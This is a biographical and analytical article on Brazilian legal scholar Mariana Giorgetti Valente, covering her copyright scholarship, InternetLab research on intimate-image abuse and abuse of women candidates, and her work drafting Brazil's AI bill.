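# Mariana Giorgetti Valente: career, research and public roles

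## Legal training and copyright research, 2003 to 2019

Mariana Giorgetti Valente is a Brazilian legal scholar who studies how law and technology affect each other. She is an assistant professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and has helped to run InternetLab, an independent research centre on law and technology in São Paulo, since it opened in 2014. In 2022 she joined the commission of jurists that drafted a law on artificial intelligence for Brazil's Senate. Over roughly the past fifteen years, Brazil has written a general law for the internet, argued over who is responsible for what people post online, and begun work on an AI law. Valente has studied or taken part in much of this, and she came to it from copyright, where disputes over access and control had begun much earlier.

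The general law is the Marco Civil da Internet (Law 12.965/2014), which sets users' rights and the liability of online services. The Ministry of Justice drafted it with the Center for Technology and Society, a research unit at the law school of the Getúlio Vargas Foundation (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro. They opened the process to the public in October 2009 and received more than 800 substantive contributions in the first round. President Dilma Rousseff sent the bill to Congress in August 2011, where it stalled. The government made it a priority after revelations in 2013 about American surveillance of Brazilian networks, and Rousseff signed it on April 23, 2014.

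Under Article 19, a platform is generally liable for a user's content only if it disobeys a court order to remove it. If someone posts a false accusation against a neighbour, the neighbour can complain and the platform may remove the post under its own terms, but it owes no damages for leaving the post up before a judge rules. Platforms therefore have no legal reason to delete everything that draws a complaint, but the person harmed may have to wait for a ruling. Article 21 makes an exception for intimate images shared without the consent of the people in them. A platform that fails to act on a victim's notice becomes liable even without a court order. These rules held until 2025, when the Supreme Federal Court struck down part of Article 19.

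Article 19 does not cover copyright infringement, which its second paragraph leaves to a separate law. Congress had still not passed that law when *Reforma da Lei de Direitos Autorais* (Lana, Houang and Becari, 2023) mapped the interests at stake in copyright reform. The main copyright statute dates from 1998, before most Brazilians were online, and Valente spent much of her first decade of research on it.

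### Training and first posts

Valente's first qualification was a certificate in data processing from the University of Campinas in 2003, according to *Mariana Valente*, the curriculum vitae on the site of her St. Gallen institute, ILE-HSG. She then studied law at the University of São Paulo, earning her first degree in 2009, a master's in 2013 and a doctorate in 2018. She also spent time at Yale's Linkage Program in 2006, at LMU Munich in 2007 for a certificate in German law, and at the law school in Berkeley in 2017 as a visiting doctoral student.

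Both of Valente's graduate degrees are in the sociology of law, according to NIC.br's *O Direito Autoral e a Internet no Século XXI* (2020), the report of a round table at which she spoke. Her copyright work mostly concerns questions typical of that field, such as who wanted a rule, who opposed it and how it affects the people under it, rather than the conventional question of how a judge should read it. She assisted in teaching the subject at São Paulo from 2006 to 2012. In 2008 she also became a researcher in the law and democracy group at CEBRAP, a social science institute in the same city. There she co-wrote studies for a Ministry of Justice research programme, according to GISWatch's *Mariana Giorgetti Valente*.

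Valente learned copyright in practice at the São Paulo Museum of Modern Art, where she was legal coordinator from 2009 to 2012. She then moved to FGV's Center for Technology and Society as a researcher and teacher. At FGV she co-coordinated a project on copyright and business models in digital music, and was one of the legal coordinators of Creative Commons Brazil.

Valente led the Brazilian chapter of Creative Commons from 2019 to 2021. Creative Commons is an international non-profit that publishes standard licences authors can use to give away some of their rights. Copyright law by default reserves nearly every use to the author, so a teacher who wants to adapt a text has to find the author and ask. A Creative Commons licence gives permission in advance, for example to anyone who credits the author and makes no money from the adaptation. In September 2020 Valente spoke for the chapter and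 for InternetLab at the round table on a European Union directive that envisages automated detection and removal of copyrighted material on platforms.

### Museums and their archives

Licences of this kind help only when the author has chosen one, and most works in museum storerooms were never licensed this way. In 2010 archivists, librarians, conservators and curators from São Paulo institutions formed a working group on museum archives. Its copyright subgroup, which Valente came to coordinate, began writing a reference text for similar institutions in 2012. Two years later the subgroup began working with the FGV team, whose Digital Collections project ran from 2014 to 2016 with Valente as a consultant. The project concluded that museums, archives and libraries across Brazil faced the same difficulties when they tried to digitise their collections.

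Two books came out in 2017. One, which Inter-American Dialogue's *Mariana Valente* lists as *Memórias Digitais*, covers the state of digitisation in Brazilian collections. The other is the reference text, *Manual de direito autoral para museus, arquivos e bibliotecas* (Valente and Freitas, 2017). It begins with a complaint Valente and Freitas had heard in both projects, that people who work in museums, archives and libraries find copyright a threatening and above all opaque obstacle, and that hardly any institution has someone on staff to deal with it.

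Much of the opacity comes from the distinction between a work and the object that carries it. As Valente and Freitas put it, whoever buys a novel may tear it up, because the buyer owns the paper. Buying the book does not give them the right to copy and publish the text. The same distinction applies to a painting, and copyright in the image survives even if the canvas burns. A museum can therefore own a painting and hang it, but still need permission from the painter's heirs to put a photograph of it online.

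The manual's account of why copyright has limits matters more for the later work. Valente and Freitas note that the answer depends on what one thinks copyright is for. If it exists to encourage new works, its scope should be whatever encourages the most, though they add that scholars disagree sharply about whether it encourages any. If it is a form of property, it has a social function, as land does. They then argue from the legal texts. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects both authors' interests and everyone's right to take part in cultural life, and Brazil's constitution contains both authors' rights and rights to education and culture. Legislators and judges therefore have to weigh the two. On this reading, the end of the copyright term and the list of free uses help balance rights that have equal standing. This is a stronger position than asking authors to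 be generous, and it is close to the "access to knowledge" view that copyright should leave room for the public to use, study and share works.

### Music, royalties and streaming

The FGV work on digital music produced its own book, *Da rádio ao streaming* (Francisco, Valente and Ignàcio, 2016), which covers copyright, music and the Central Collection Office (ECAD) in nearly 400 pages. A radio station plays thousands of songs and cannot bargain with each songwriter, so under a system dating from a 1973 law, a single office, ECAD, licenses public performance of music on behalf of all the rights holders' associations, collects the fees and distributes them. *Análise dos efeitos da Lei n. 12.853/13 como uma política de regulação* (2019) compares this arrangement to a network industry with ECAD as its hub. Drawing on the 2016 book, it adds that the 1973 law also set up a national copyright council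 to supervise the system and guide government policy.

Streaming strained this system because nobody had settled what kind of use a stream is. Lana and colleagues, who refer readers to Valente's 2016 work on how the revenue is divided, explain that the legal category determines who gets most of the money. If a stream is a public performance, ECAD collects the money and two thirds goes to the authors' side, which in practice means music publishers. The remaining third goes to the holders of neighbouring rights, the lesser rights that the law gives to performers, record producers and broadcasters. If a stream is instead a reproduction, like pressing a disc, the record companies keep most of the money and pass a small percentage to the composer.

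A year after the book appeared, the STJ, Brazil's highest court on federal statutes, decided a case between ECAD and the online radio station Oi FM. It held that ECAD may collect on music streams. In 2019 the federal government asked the public whether to reform the copyright law but never published the replies. Lana and colleagues obtained 94 redacted documents after several freedom of information appeals and analysed 42 of them. Music publishers supported the ruling, and an organisation from the collective licensing system wanted Congress to write it into the law. Associations of record companies and producers wanted streaming removed from ECAD's remit, and one of them complained that only 13.8 percent of ECAD's distributions reached producers.

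Lana and colleagues think the court read the statute correctly, since its definition of public performance covers transmission by any means. They are less sure that the result makes sense. Collective licensing exists because songwriters could not keep track of who was playing their songs, which may no longer be a problem on streaming services. Requiring the platforms themselves to be transparent and pay fairly might serve musicians better.

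### How Brazil got its 1998 copyright law

In her doctoral thesis, *Reconstrução do debate legislativo sobre direito autoral no Brasil*, Valente (2018) set out to explain how Law 9.610/98, the statute behind all of these disputes, came about. The thesis covers 1989 to 1998 and combines sociology of law with critical legal history. Morato gives the official story in a few lines in *Direito de Autor na Sociedade da Comunicação*, a set of slides for law students at São Paulo. In that account, Senator Luiz Viana Filho introduced a bill in 1989, it reached the Chamber of Deputies in August 1990, and it became law on February 19, 1998.

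Valente shows that legislators were debating two bills, Luiz Viana's and the Genoino bill, which came just before it and to which they kept returning. She reads the bills as expressing rival models of copyright, which she calls the model of economic exploitation and the model of the author as creator. Her summary lists the bills and the models in the same order, which suggests that Luiz Viana's bill matches the first model and Genoino's the second. Roughly, the first model treats copyright as an asset that should pass easily to whoever invests in a work. In the second, copyright stays attached to the person who made the work, and the law may have to protect that person from a bad bargain. Authors, artists and their associations opposed the industries that depend on copyright. The two sides fought over individual rules, so Valente follows particular legal institutions rather than general principles.

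Performers' contracts are one example of this conflict. A 1978 law on the performing professions forbids performers, such as actors who dub films, to sign away their rights as part of a contract for services, so that later uses of the recording can bring them further payment. The ban fits the idea of the author as creator because it applies even if the actor has signed such a contract. In the film companies' view, a film has many contributors, so the producer needs to hold all the rights. The 1998 law does not expressly repeat the ban. In a chapter for Wachowicz and Cortiano's *Sociedade informacional & propriedade intelectual* (2021), Hiago Andrioti Cordioli reports that distributors make dubbing actors hand over all their rights for seventy years, and argues that such contracts are void under both laws. In the 2019 consultation, an audiovisual group asked for the repeal of the 1978 ban.

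Lana and colleagues, citing the book Valente based on her thesis, point out that the drafters of the 1998 law had already argued about whether ECAD should exist, how it should work, and whether film should have collective licensing too.

International commitments also limited what the two camps could settle between themselves. Valente describes how Brazilian foreign policy, geopolitics and disagreement over how a treaty becomes part of national law all affected the debate, with the executive pressing Congress to honour commitments Brazil had made abroad. The timing of TRIPS, the agreement that ties intellectual property to membership of the World Trade Organization, helps to explain this pressure. It dates from 1994, about halfway through the debate, and from then on anyone in Congress who wanted weaker protection had to answer the objection that Brazil had already promised otherwise. Valente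 concludes that these processes left less room for deliberation. That seems right, though it is hard to tell how much the treaties constrained legislators and how much the government used them as a convenient argument for a law it wanted anyway.

The thesis's most striking finding is that the conflict between protection and public access, the great copyright conflict of the following decades, did not figure in the debate at all. Valente's third model, access to knowledge, came in only afterwards. This is partly because only business groups and authors' representatives took part in the discussion in the 1990s, as Lana and colleagues report from her book. Civil society groups such as Creative Commons and the Wikimedia Foundation gained influence over copyright policy only in the 2000s. The law therefore offers little to a museum that wants to digitise its archive, and on Valente's account nobody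 had to overcome opposition from museums to produce this result.

The book was published in 2019 as *A construção do direito autoral no Brasil*. Wachowicz and Cortiano describe a graduate seminar at the Federal University of Paraná that read it as its example of contemporary Brazilian scholarship, alongside foreign authors including Manuel Castells and Lawrence Lessig. Valente attended the session. The seminar's choice of her book is some evidence of her standing, but it does not test the book's argument. Lana and colleagues' use of the book does not test it either, since Lana and Houang worked at InternetLab.

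Interest groups disagree more openly, and they disagree about the access to knowledge model itself. The 1998 law lists the uses that need no permission, and the STJ has repeatedly treated the list as examples that judges may add to. In 2019 music and film companies wanted Congress to declare the list closed. Civil society groups wanted a longer list, partly because schools and archives will not risk a use that only case law supports. They also complained that the law limits students to copying "small excerpts" without defining the phrase.

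*Direito Autoral e Educação* (Valente, Pavarin and Luciano, 2019) examines how Brazilian statute and courts treat educational uses of copyrighted works, and traces the international debate from the Berne Convention of 1886 to a proposed treaty on education and research. One civil society submission to the 2019 consultation presented the proposed treaty as a model. Technology companies also wanted new exceptions that would let computers copy works to analyse them, an issue that Brazil's AI bill later reopened.

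## Building InternetLab and its research on gender and technology, 2014 to 2022

Valente founded InternetLab with Dennys Antonialli and Francisco Brito Cruz in 2014, while she was still working on her copyright thesis. All three were researchers with ties to the University of São Paulo. Antonialli had worked on technology and civil liberties for the American Civil Liberties Union in Northern California, according to FAPESP's *Dennys Marcelo Antonialli*. Brito Cruz had coordinated the university's Law, Internet and Society group since 2012, according to WAN-IFRA's *Francisco Carvalho de Brito Cruz*.

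In a letter for InternetLab's yearbook (2017), the three directors explained why they had not simply stayed at the university. They wanted to use research to change policy, and the university's bureaucracy left them too little money and freedom to do that. They also thought Brazilian legal scholarship stuck too closely to textbooks and courtroom practice, and that lawyers and judges knew too little about how the technology worked. They planned to find out what happened to people's rights online and take the findings to courts, Congress and companies.

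InternetLab ran the Law, Internet and Society group as a course with the law school, and Valente coordinated and taught it from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016, its students met the deputy in charge of a bill on intimate images to discuss a technical note they had written about the bill.

Valente co-founded InternetLab in 2014, and sources differ on her title there. InternetLab's publications from 2016 and 2017 list her and Brito Cruz as directors and Antonialli as executive director. Her curriculum vitae at ILE-HSG lists her as associate director for the whole period since 2014. "Director" and "associate director" are probably two names for the same post.

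InternetLab is a non-profit whose donors in 2016 and 2017 included the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, Global Partners Digital, Google Brasil and the law firm Pinheiro Neto. Three groups of donors provided 71, 28 and 1 percent of its 2016 income. Judging by the donor list, these were probably foundations and other non-profits, companies, and individuals, in that order. InternetLab required all funders to let it design and run its projects independently, publish any analysis and take any position.

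InternetLab also made a practice of talking to companies as well as legislators, because its directors thought this was necessary for anyone who wanted to change policy, given how much of what people can do online depends on companies' terms of use. In November 2016, for example, it brought Facebook together with leaders of social movements to discuss the platform's rules on speech and violence.

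### Intimate images in the São Paulo courts

In 2013 the Brazilian press reported that two teenage girls had killed themselves after former boyfriends circulated intimate videos of them. Activists, academics and politicians proposed different remedies, but most agreed that existing law was inadequate. *O Corpo é o Código* ("The Body is the Code"), the first large study Valente coordinated at InternetLab, examined whether they were right (Valente, Neris and colleagues, 2016). With money from the Ford Foundation, the team spent a year interviewing 15 people, including lawyers, public defenders, prosecutors and activists, and reading court decisions.

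The book uses the term "non-consensual dissemination of intimate images". It rejects the usual name, "revenge porn", as uninformative and prejudiced. Many people who spread such images are not taking revenge. InternetLab had already made this point in the title of an earlier GISWatch report on teenage girls, *Not revenge, not porn*.

Judges did not use the popular name either. A search for it among the appeal decisions of the São Paulo Court of Justice, the country's largest court, returned nothing. The team therefore combined seven terms such as "nudity" and "intimate photo" with seven such as "WhatsApp" and "Facebook", and sorted the results by hand, mainly to remove ordinary child pornography cases. At first they kept only disputes between people who had been in a relationship, which left 36. But appeal decisions often describe the facts too briefly to show whether the people had been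 in a relationship, so the team dropped this requirement, which brought the total to 90.

| Type of case | Decisions | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal, adult victim | 18 | Convicted in 15 |
| Criminal, victim under 18 | 17 | Ruled against the defendant in 9 |
| Criminal, age unclear | 1 | Not counted in either group |
| Civil, against individuals | 16 | Awarded moral damages in 9, from R$2,000 to R$35,000 |
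| Civil, against online services | 38 | Mostly upheld rulings in the victim's favour |

The 15 convictions in 18 cases only partly answer the complaint that the law does nothing, because just two of the cases were about images that someone had circulated, and the defendants won both on procedural grounds. Most of the others involved threats, extortion or rape by someone who held the images. The researchers had expected to find mostly dissemination, and they concluded that much of the violence happens before anything appears online.

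Procedure explains much of the gap. Brazil had no specific crime at the time, so circulating an adult's intimate images counted as defamation or insult. The state does not prosecute these offences, so the victim has to bring the case, normally with a lawyer, within six months of learning who did it. Because the penalties are low, most such cases go to special courts for minor offences, where the accused can often avoid a trial by accepting community service. Appeals from those courts do not go to the Court of Justice. The 90 decisions are therefore poor evidence of how an ordinary dissemination case ends and more useful for showing how few such cases reach the Court of Justice, though the method cannot distinguish victims who gave up from those whose cases ended in the lower courts.

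The results for minors were the least expected. Brazil's statute on children and adolescents is supposed to give them extra protection, and the state prosecutes without waiting for a complaint. Yet defendants won eight of the 17 cases, and in six of those the appeal court changed a harsher lower-court ruling. Valente and her colleagues attribute this partly to the statute's definition of pornography, which covers only explicit sexual activity or the display of genitals for sexual purposes and so leaves out many nude photographs. Defendants could also argue that they had not known the victim's age. The researchers also suspect that judges associate the crime with paedophiles and hesitate to apply it to, say, a boy who shared pictures of a classmate. That is plausible, but it is an impression from a small number of rulings.

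Prosecutors and lawyers also rarely used the Maria da Penha Law on domestic violence, which covers psychological and moral violence by a current or former partner. Applying it would have taken these cases out of the minor-offence courts, but it came up in only two of the 18 cases with adult victims. The authors first thought Congress had no need to mention intimate images in the law, since its wording already covered them. They changed their minds after seeing how rarely anyone invoked it.

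Online services did worse in court than individuals. Most of the appeals came from companies that objected to orders to remove material or identify a user, and judges seldom accepted their argument that compliance was technically impossible or amounted to censorship. Article 21 of the Marco Civil, the exception for intimate images, was then barely two years old. The authors thought it was too early to measure its effect, but saw signs that platforms were removing such material faster.

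Part of the book covers a practice that hardly fits any of these laws. In poor districts on the edge of São Paulo, teenagers made "TOP 10" lists that ranked local girls by their supposed sexual behaviour, and spread them in videos, on WhatsApp and as graffiti. Many of the pictures showed no nudity, so Article 21 did not apply to them, and nobody could remove a video from thousands of phones. Local activists painted over the graffiti and held workshops in schools. They told the researchers that some health workers had dismissed the lists as boys' pranks, and that some teachers had blamed the girls. The activists, who worked mostly with black girls and women, distrusted the police and courts. They asked for education about gender and violence rather than more prosecutions, at a time when conservative groups were campaigning to keep the subject out of schools.

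### Did Brazil need a new crime?

By 2016 members of Congress had introduced ten bills on intimate images in three years, and most of the effort went into criminal penalties. Valente and colleagues took the case for such penalties seriously, since criminalising an act marks it publicly as wrong and several victims had asked for it. Some of the bills would also have moved the offence from the Penal Code's chapter on honour to the one on sexual freedom. Defamation, an offence against honour, protects a woman's reputation, so using it implies that the images disgrace her, whereas a sexual offence is a wrong against her whatever anyone thinks of the pictures.

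They countered that criminal law treats a problem rooted in sexism as a quarrel between one offender and one victim. They also noticed that the demand for a criminal response came mainly from victims with some money and access to the press, while activists in the poorer districts resisted it. They still saw a role for the law, and wanted better access to the courts, more use of the domestic violence law, more openness from platforms about what they remove, and education.

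Valente refined the argument in an article for GenderIT on whether Brazil needed new laws. She argued that longer sentences would change nothing for women who could not afford to bring a case. She also warned that Brazil enforces its criminal law selectively, and that punishment without prevention would reinforce existing inequalities. Although the study is known for finding that legal remedies already existed, Valente supported one legal reform, the only one that mattered in her view, which was to make the state responsible for prosecuting so that poor women could use the law too. She objected to the bill the lower house had approved, which omitted this reform. The Senate had since added it, and the lower house was due to consider the revised bill when she wrote.

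In 2018 Congress made circulating intimate images without consent a specific crime, under Article 218-C of the Penal Code, and made the state responsible for prosecuting it. Weiblen (2021), a prosecutor in Santa Catarina, defends criminalisation, arguing that other deterrents do not work. This is a stronger claim than Valente's. She wanted public prosecution mainly because it would open the courts to more women. The 90 decisions all predate the 2018 law, so they cannot settle whether the threat of prison deters anyone.

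### Abuse against women candidates

InternetLab had followed arguments about gender and race in elections since the 2016 municipal races. In 2018 it joined other groups in collecting complaints of abuse. The groups meant to pass these on to the authorities, but institutional difficulties prevented it, and the material went instead to election observers from the Organization of American States (InternetLab, 2019).

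MonitorA, which began in 2020, was more systematic. InternetLab ran it with the feminist magazine *AzMina*, in partnership with the Update Institute, and Volt Data Lab built the data analysis tool. InternetLab's work on it was part of a project with the Indian organisation IT for Change, and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded that project. In *Monitora*, Gomes, Libório and colleagues (2021) followed 147 women and 28 men standing for mayor, deputy mayor or city council in 13 states. Valente was one of the report's eight writers and researchers. The credits for the 2022 and 2024 editions list her only as a collaborator (InternetLab, *MonitorA*, 2025), so only the first edition can fairly count as her research.

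The team collected about 1.6 million tweets, 632,000 Instagram comments and 50,000 YouTube comments between late September and late November 2020. A program searched them for a list of offensive terms, and researchers read a selection of the matches, mainly those that other users had liked or shared. In the first month, they found 1,261 offensive tweets aimed at women candidates, about 40 a day. About 42 percent of these were moral attacks, 27 percent mocked the candidate's weight, and 18 percent tried to discredit her in some other way. More than half of the offensive tweets about Joice Hasselmann, who was running for mayor of São Paulo, were about her body.

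Only three of the 1,261 tweets were classified as racism. That figure seems too low, since Gomes and colleagues also examined tweets to Benedita da Silva, a black candidate for mayor of Rio de Janeiro, and found users comparing her to animals and calling black women ugly. Tweets were categorised by their predominant type of offence, so a racist remark about a woman's looks or politics could easily be counted in another category. A list of words will also miss abuse that uses other words.

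The researchers compared six women with their six male opponents in the second round. Users attacked the women for their looks, age and private lives, and the men mostly for their record, with phrases such as "worst mayor". Men who were old, gay or transgender were also abused for who they were. The researchers looked at no more than the 100 most popular offensive tweets for each candidate, so the comparison shows a difference in the kind of abuse, not the amount. They also acknowledge that the study left out Facebook, that it counted only comments addressed directly to a candidate, and that candidates could delete abuse on Instagram before anyone collected it. They therefore said only that abuse was more visible on Twitter, not that Twitter was worse than the other platforms.

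By the 2022 general election, the researchers felt they no longer had to prove that the problem existed and were more worried about protecting candidates without silencing voters. Araújo, Libório and colleagues (2023), in *MonitorA 2022*, added Facebook and a new partner, Núcleo Jornalismo, and followed 198 women and 24 men, though their summary gives 198 candidates in all. They also divided hostile language into insults and attacks. Insults, such as "thief" or "liar", are used against any politician and may express a real complaint about corruption. Attacks try to make the person inferior, often as a member of a group, such as by telling a woman to go back to the kitchen or calling a black candidate a monkey. The researchers thought platforms should remove attacks but need not, in principle, remove insults.

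This rule is usable and more careful than most, but the line between insults and attacks is less firm than the word list suggests. "Incompetent" counts as an insult and "illiterate" as an attack. The team had to debate many cases and admitted that the classification depends on culture and context. They also saw that thousands of insults may do more to drive a woman out of politics than one attack, a problem that no rule about single posts can solve.

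In publicity for the project, Lu Belin reported in *AzMina* that 3,182 of 10,346 posts were offensive to women candidates. The project had already picked out those 10,346 posts as potentially offensive, so the share among all tweets to candidates must have been far lower than the one in three stated in the heading.

The 2022 edition also returned to the question of whether legal protections help people in practice. Congress had passed a law against gender-based political violence in 2021. Lawyers working with the project searched court records and found 12 cases from the campaign period. Eight concerned harassment or threats, and only one of those took place on a digital platform. The lawyers found no complaint from the campaign that had led to a criminal prosecution. Araújo and colleagues blamed slow procedure and a confusing number of places to complain, obstacles similar to those Valente's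 team had found in 2016.

### Platforms, teaching and data justice

Valente did not fully agree with either of the groups she worked among about platform liability. Digital rights activists saw the court-order rule in Article 19 of the Marco Civil as a victory. In the same article on new laws, Valente agreed with them that wider liability could lead platforms to remove too much, and added that censorship harms women in particular. But she defended the exception in Article 21 and argued that activists should not treat limits on liability as dogma. She and her colleagues had feared that people who object to nudity would flood platforms with false notices, and she wrote that this had not happened. The evidence for that is fairly thin, because for the 2016 book, at least, the team had found companies hard to interview and had relied largely on their published terms of use.

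According to ILE-HSG, Valente served in 2021 and 2022 on TikTok's Trust and Safety Council for Brazil, a panel of outside experts that advised the platform. The Inter-American Dialogue lists her as a speaker at an online event on what Donald Trump's removal from social media meant for Latin America.

Valente taught at Insper, a private university in São Paulo, in executive education from 2019 to 2022 and in graduate studies from 2021. She also wrote or edited *Deu nos Autos* (2017), which shares its title with a newspaper column in which InternetLab explained court decisions about the internet to general readers.

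In the A+ Alliance directory, Valente describes her research as covering online gender-based violence and "data justice involving women". Data justice roughly means fairness in how institutions collect information about people and how they treat people based on it. It is broader than privacy. For example, a benefits office that demanded far more personal information from poor mothers than the state asks of richer families would raise a question of data justice even if it kept every file secure.

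InternetLab had put a related problem on its agenda for 2018 and 2019. Its directors were concerned that machine learning could reproduce discrimination, especially in countries like Brazil that import systems built for different societies. They noted that the risk was greater because Brazil did not yet have a general law on personal data.

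## Drafting Brazil's AI bill, 2022 to 2026

By early 2022 Brazil's Senate had three short bills on artificial intelligence to consider. The Chamber of Deputies had already passed Bill 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck. Its ten articles set out principles and left detailed rules to the regulators of each sector. Bill 5.051/2019 would have allowed AI only to assist human decisions and made a system's supervisor liable for any damage. Bill 872/2021 listed objectives, guidelines and general obligations in six articles. Senator Eduardo Gomes, as the Senate's rapporteur on AI, reported on bills and revised their text. His *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) summarises all three.

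On February 17, 2022, the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a Commission of Jurists to draft one text that could replace the three. Valente was one of its 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the STJ, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The minutes of its first meeting, on March 30, include a message from Pacheco with questions he thought Congress had to explore, such as who is legally responsible for harm involving AI and how to counter racist results from facial recognition (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

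Bismarck explained at that meeting that he had deliberately kept to principles so that Brazilian universities and companies would have room to develop the technology. The commission then heard more than 50 experts in 12 panels over four days in April and May, and they mostly wanted more than principles. Summing up the hearings in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Mendes reported wide agreement that principles may help a judge but give a developer little idea of what to do. One speaker had pointed out that none of the three bills contained a procedure for assessing risk. Liability experts had criticised Bill 21/2020 because it would generally have required victims to prove fault.

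On May 18, after the hearings, the commission decided to divide the drafting among five subgroups. It also held an international seminar in June and received 102 written submissions, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The work took about twice the 120 days the Senate had first allowed.

### Valente's part in the commission

Each member had about three minutes to speak at the commission's first meeting. Valente's statement is the best record of her views on AI regulation from this period, because the commission debated almost entirely in private. She wanted a law that encouraged the technology while protecting privacy, self-determination and freedom from discrimination. It should fit Brazil's technological, social and economic conditions, and leave room to act later where the technology was still too new to regulate. Hardly anyone there would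 have disagreed with these aims. She spent the rest of her time on three subjects she thought her colleagues had neglected.

She was concerned about the state's use of algorithms to make decisions, especially about vulnerable people, and asked what special requirements such decisions should meet. She also wanted the commission to discuss banning technologies whose risks far exceed their benefits. Her example was facial recognition in policing, which several jurisdictions were considering banning because it can discriminate against and stigmatise people.

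Her last subject was copyright in databases, which she called one of the most important issues for AI and one of the least discussed. Developers build AI systems by using computers to analyse large collections of text and other data, which is called text and data mining. This normally requires copying the material, and copyright may cover the copying. Several countries, mostly in the global North, had laws that explicitly allowed mining, but Brazil did not.

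Valente saw three harms in this. Brazilian researchers could not be sure that their work was legal. They also had poorer data, and a system trained on data that leaves out some groups is more likely to discriminate against those groups. Finally, a laboratory in a country that permits mining could mine Brazilian databases about Brazilians, while a Brazilian laboratory could not mine foreign ones.

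The argument about discrimination is unusual, since people more often treat copyright and bias as separate problems. It is also incomplete, because permission to mine lets developers use more varied data but does not require them to. Still, it brought the access to knowledge view into the drafting of a law from the start. Valente's thesis had shown that nobody put forward that view in the copyright debate of the 1990s.

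She returned to the subject on April 29, when she and Victor Marcel Pinheiro moderated a hearing on the economic context of AI, innovation, databases, copyright and mining. The transcript is in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Valente asked the whole panel how a law could deal in practice with biased judgements, discrimination, unequal access to information and risks to life. Rogéria Leoni Cruz, legal director of the Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo, answered that people should be able to find out which information influenced a result, and that someone should monitor systems for harmful effects once they are in use. Samanta Oliveira, who spoke for an association of online businesses, mentioned that the science ministry was discussing a shared database for testing systems.

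Valente asked Allan Rocha de Souza, a copyright scholar at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, a separate question about the data mining clause in Bill 21/2020. She wanted to know whether the clause was any good, and whether a law written now should deal with mining at all, or with who owns what an AI system produces. Souza thought the clause was much better than nothing but badly worded. He also thought mining was more ready for legislation than most other AI issues, so Congress should pass a separate law on it sooner. He said Brazilian researchers were already losing out, because in joint projects their partners in Singapore, Korea or Japan did the mining and shared only the results. He did not get to the question of ownership.

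Estela Aranha, another member of the commission, was less sure because she feared that the companies with the most computing power would gain most from free access to data. Souza replied that an exception helps small developers because it lets them use the same data as large ones. Souza was right about the data, but an exception would not give small developers more computing power, so it would not resolve Aranha's concern.

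Valente also coordinated one of the five subgroups. The other coordinators were Danilo Doneda, Miriam Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller and Bruno Bioni. Mendes credited the coordinators with producing several chapters of the draft. The subgroups dealt with concepts and principles, rights and governance, the grading of risk, incentives for innovation, and supervision. The commission's minutes list the coordinators and the subjects but do not show who led which subgroup, so Valente's subject is uncertain, though the innovation group would suit her interest in mining.

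### How the draft would treat a hiring program

The commission approved its report on December 1, 2022. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Mendes described three pillars of the draft law: rights for people affected by AI, a grading of systems by risk, and governance duties for the companies involved.

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program to rank job applicants. The program has learned from the chain's past hiring to mark down anyone with a gap in employment, which happens to exclude many mothers. Under the draft, the software company is the "supplier", the supermarket chain is the "operator", and both have obligations.

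A rejected applicant would have rights against both companies, regardless of the system's level of risk. They would have to tell her in advance that she was dealing with an AI system. She could ask for an explanation of the result, contest it, and ask for a person to take part in the decision, though this last right depended on the context and the state of the technology. She could also demand that they correct discriminatory bias. The draft also covered indirect bias, so the companies could not defend themselves by showing that the program never used an applicant's sex.

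Before selling the program, the supplier would have to check whether its purpose was on a list of high-risk uses. The list included recruiting, screening and evaluating candidates, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, border control and several others. It was closed to give companies certainty, although a public authority could update it. The supplier could still sell a high-risk system under stricter conditions. The draft banned only three uses: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities to the same end, and general "social scoring" of citizens by the state.

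Because the hiring program was high-risk, the companies would have to document it, keep automatic records of its operation, test its reliability and manage its data to prevent discriminatory bias. They would also need an inclusive design team and technical means of explaining the program's results. Much of the applicant's protection depends on these duties, including her right to an explanation, which would be worth little without a record of why the program ranked her where it did.

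The risk grade also determined which liability rule would apply if the applicant sued. The supplier and operator of a high-risk system would be liable without proof of fault, each according to its part in the damage. For other systems, the court would presume fault unless the company disproved it. Both rules were better for victims than the one in Bill 21/2020, but an applicant might still struggle to show how much of the damage came from the software and how much from the way the supermarket used it.

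The draft touched on all three subjects Valente had raised in March. The members discussed a chapter on the state's use of AI but settled for one article, which would require public bodies to consult the public before using a high-risk system and to publish their assessments of it. Speakers at the hearings had suggested banning facial recognition in policing, but the draft would let police use it in real time if Congress first passed a specific law with safeguards. The draft also included a provision on data mining.

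The text does not necessarily represent Valente's own position. Other members and many of the speakers had raised the same issues, and Mendes called it a collective report and said that the members had agreed on it unanimously. Valente could therefore accept the compromise on facial recognition, but it is unclear whether she would have preferred a ban.

### From draft to Senate bill

Pacheco received the report on December 6, 2022. It ran to more than 900 pages and included a draft law of just over 40 articles. He used most of the draft in Bill 2338/2023, which had 45 articles in nine chapters. In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine this bill and nine others, with Gomes as rapporteur. Senator Marcos Pontes proposed replacing it with a text of 22 articles that would have measured risk by the likelihood and size of the harm and put more weight on federal funding for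 research and training.

Some of the opposition came from industries that wanted lighter rules. The commission had already heard their case at the April 2022 hearing, where Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, compared a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm with a driverless car in city traffic. He argued that treating them alike could make a harmless industrial use too expensive. The draft largely met this objection, because it listed autonomous vehicles as high-risk only where they endangered people.

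Other critics objected to the paperwork. A later report by Senado Federal describes an amendment that would have removed the preliminary risk assessment. Mendes had already argued that the assessment was simple, since a supplier only had to look for its product on a list. That seems right for a hiring program, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to write advertisements and another to screen applicants.

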